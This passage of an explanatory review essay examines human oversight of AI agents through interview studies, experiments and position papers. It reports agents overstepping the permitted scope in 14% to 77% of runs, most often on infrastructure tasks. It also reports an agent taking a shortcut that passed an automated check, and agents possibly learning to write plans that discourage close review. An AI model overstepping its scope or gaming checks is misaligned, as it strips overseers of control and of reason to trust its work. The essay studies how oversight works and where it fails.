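Undo also works only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the developer discovers the rounding error two weeks later, restoring the old files would also remove two weeks of good work. Recording each change separately makes it easier to reverse one without the others, though later code may already depend on the faulty change.

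In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents went beyond the permitted scope most often on tasks where undo is least dependable. They did so in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks such as editing code, cleaning up build files or managing releases. The rate was 60% for tasks that controlled deployments and traffic, and 77% for those that changed infrastructure or monitoring. Ji and colleagues explain that a change to a shared system can affect much more than the item the user named. The difference between the kinds of task is large, but the rates themselves are far above what a careful user should expect, because many of the instructions were deliberately vague.

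### Rules of thumb among 17 developers

People combine these methods. Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted the work the 17 developers described into four kinds: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it during the run and reviewing the result. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another wrote the most important piece of code by hand during planning and let the agent build the rest around it.

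Reviewing the result could be slow. One developer spent a long time reading unfamiliar code just to change a font size. Others felt they had to review everything again after each fix, in case the agent had changed something else. To cope with this, they relied on four rules of thumb:

| Rule of thumb | What developers did | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The plan shows what the agent did | Checked the plan instead of following the work | The assistant tested by He and colleagues got a third of the tasks with good plans wrong |
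| Code that passes its tests is correct | Looked at test results instead of the code | Large programs passed their visible tests and failed hidden ones |
| A quick look will reveal any problems | Skimmed summaries, explanations and function names | People missed most silent defects even in a single short function |
| It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | Accepted its use of languages or libraries they didn't know | The reviewer is least able to spot a mistake there |

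The developers applied these rules selectively. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues would rely on them to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Some said that test results could replace reading the code only if the tests themselves were good.

The fourth rule is the hardest to defend. One participant had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if the agents agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but two agents trained on similar material may make the same mistake.

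Dhanorkar and colleagues call these rules necessary adaptations, not laziness, because no one could keep up with everything the agents produce. Even if the rules are necessary, they may not be reliable, and the interviews didn't measure how many errors got through.

### Has oversight changed form or weakened?

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues partly support this, since the developers they spoke to did much of their oversight before the agent started. On this view, the decline in permission prompts is a poor measure of how much control people have.

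Passi and Singh reply that intervention is of little use unless the user knows what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and has real control over it. In the products they have observed, pause buttons and approval prompts get more attention than helping users understand the work. They suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done.

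Researchers asked Magentic-One, a five-agent Microsoft system, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. A user could inspect every step, but few would read that much to check one answer.

Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group average, so the answer passed the automated check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

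Another example suggests that a well-chosen display can help. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a researcher plotted the position of each front leg and checked that the two lines rose and fell in turn. If they didn't, the analysis had already gone wrong. The researcher could check this at a glance instead of reading a long log. But the plot would still look plausible if an error shifted every label by one video frame.

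These cases show how oversight can fail but don't measure how often it does. Passi also co-wrote the interview study and Mitchell and colleagues' position paper, so the three works are not independent.

### Does using agents erode the skill to oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they argue that skills fade without use, so people who delegate work become worse at judging whether an agent has done it properly. Newcomers may never learn the work well enough to judge it at all. If tired reviewers approve plans that are easy to skim, and a company trains its agents on those approvals, the agents may also learn to produce plans that discourage close reading, which could weaken oversight further.

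Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI, including early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model and studies that link AI use to weaker critical thinking. For agents, they rely largely on developers' own accounts, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. They cite no study that measures whether people who supervise agents get worse at it over time. The closest evidence elsewhere is that 400 code reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience, but improvements in the agents' code could also explain this.

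They also have not observed the training loop in a deployed agent. It is plausible because people already prefer chatbots that agree with them and trust those chatbots more. A company could weaken the loop by not treating every approval as proof of good work.

One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts and the person has to keep up with a plan in progress. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt in time. The first argument is weaker for a coding agent that can pause safely, since its user doesn't have to keep up in real time.

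The paper partly accepts the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but points out that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust and don't help an exhausted reviewer. The browser-agent experiment gives some support to the concern about trust, since people who missed an error were more confident with the improved display.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated this and that people will always want conflicting things from a flexible system. They add that training on human preferences can't fix oversight if the people giving the ratings are no longer paying attention.

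Their proposed remedies go beyond the product's design. Reviewers could write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, take turns at the job, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers could stop rewarding people for how much they approve, and could plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers. A reviewer who misses several might need a break or more training.

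Planted errors would also test Anthropic's view more fairly than interruption rates do, because they would show whether experienced users step in when it matters. But Mitchell and colleagues concede that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff performance.
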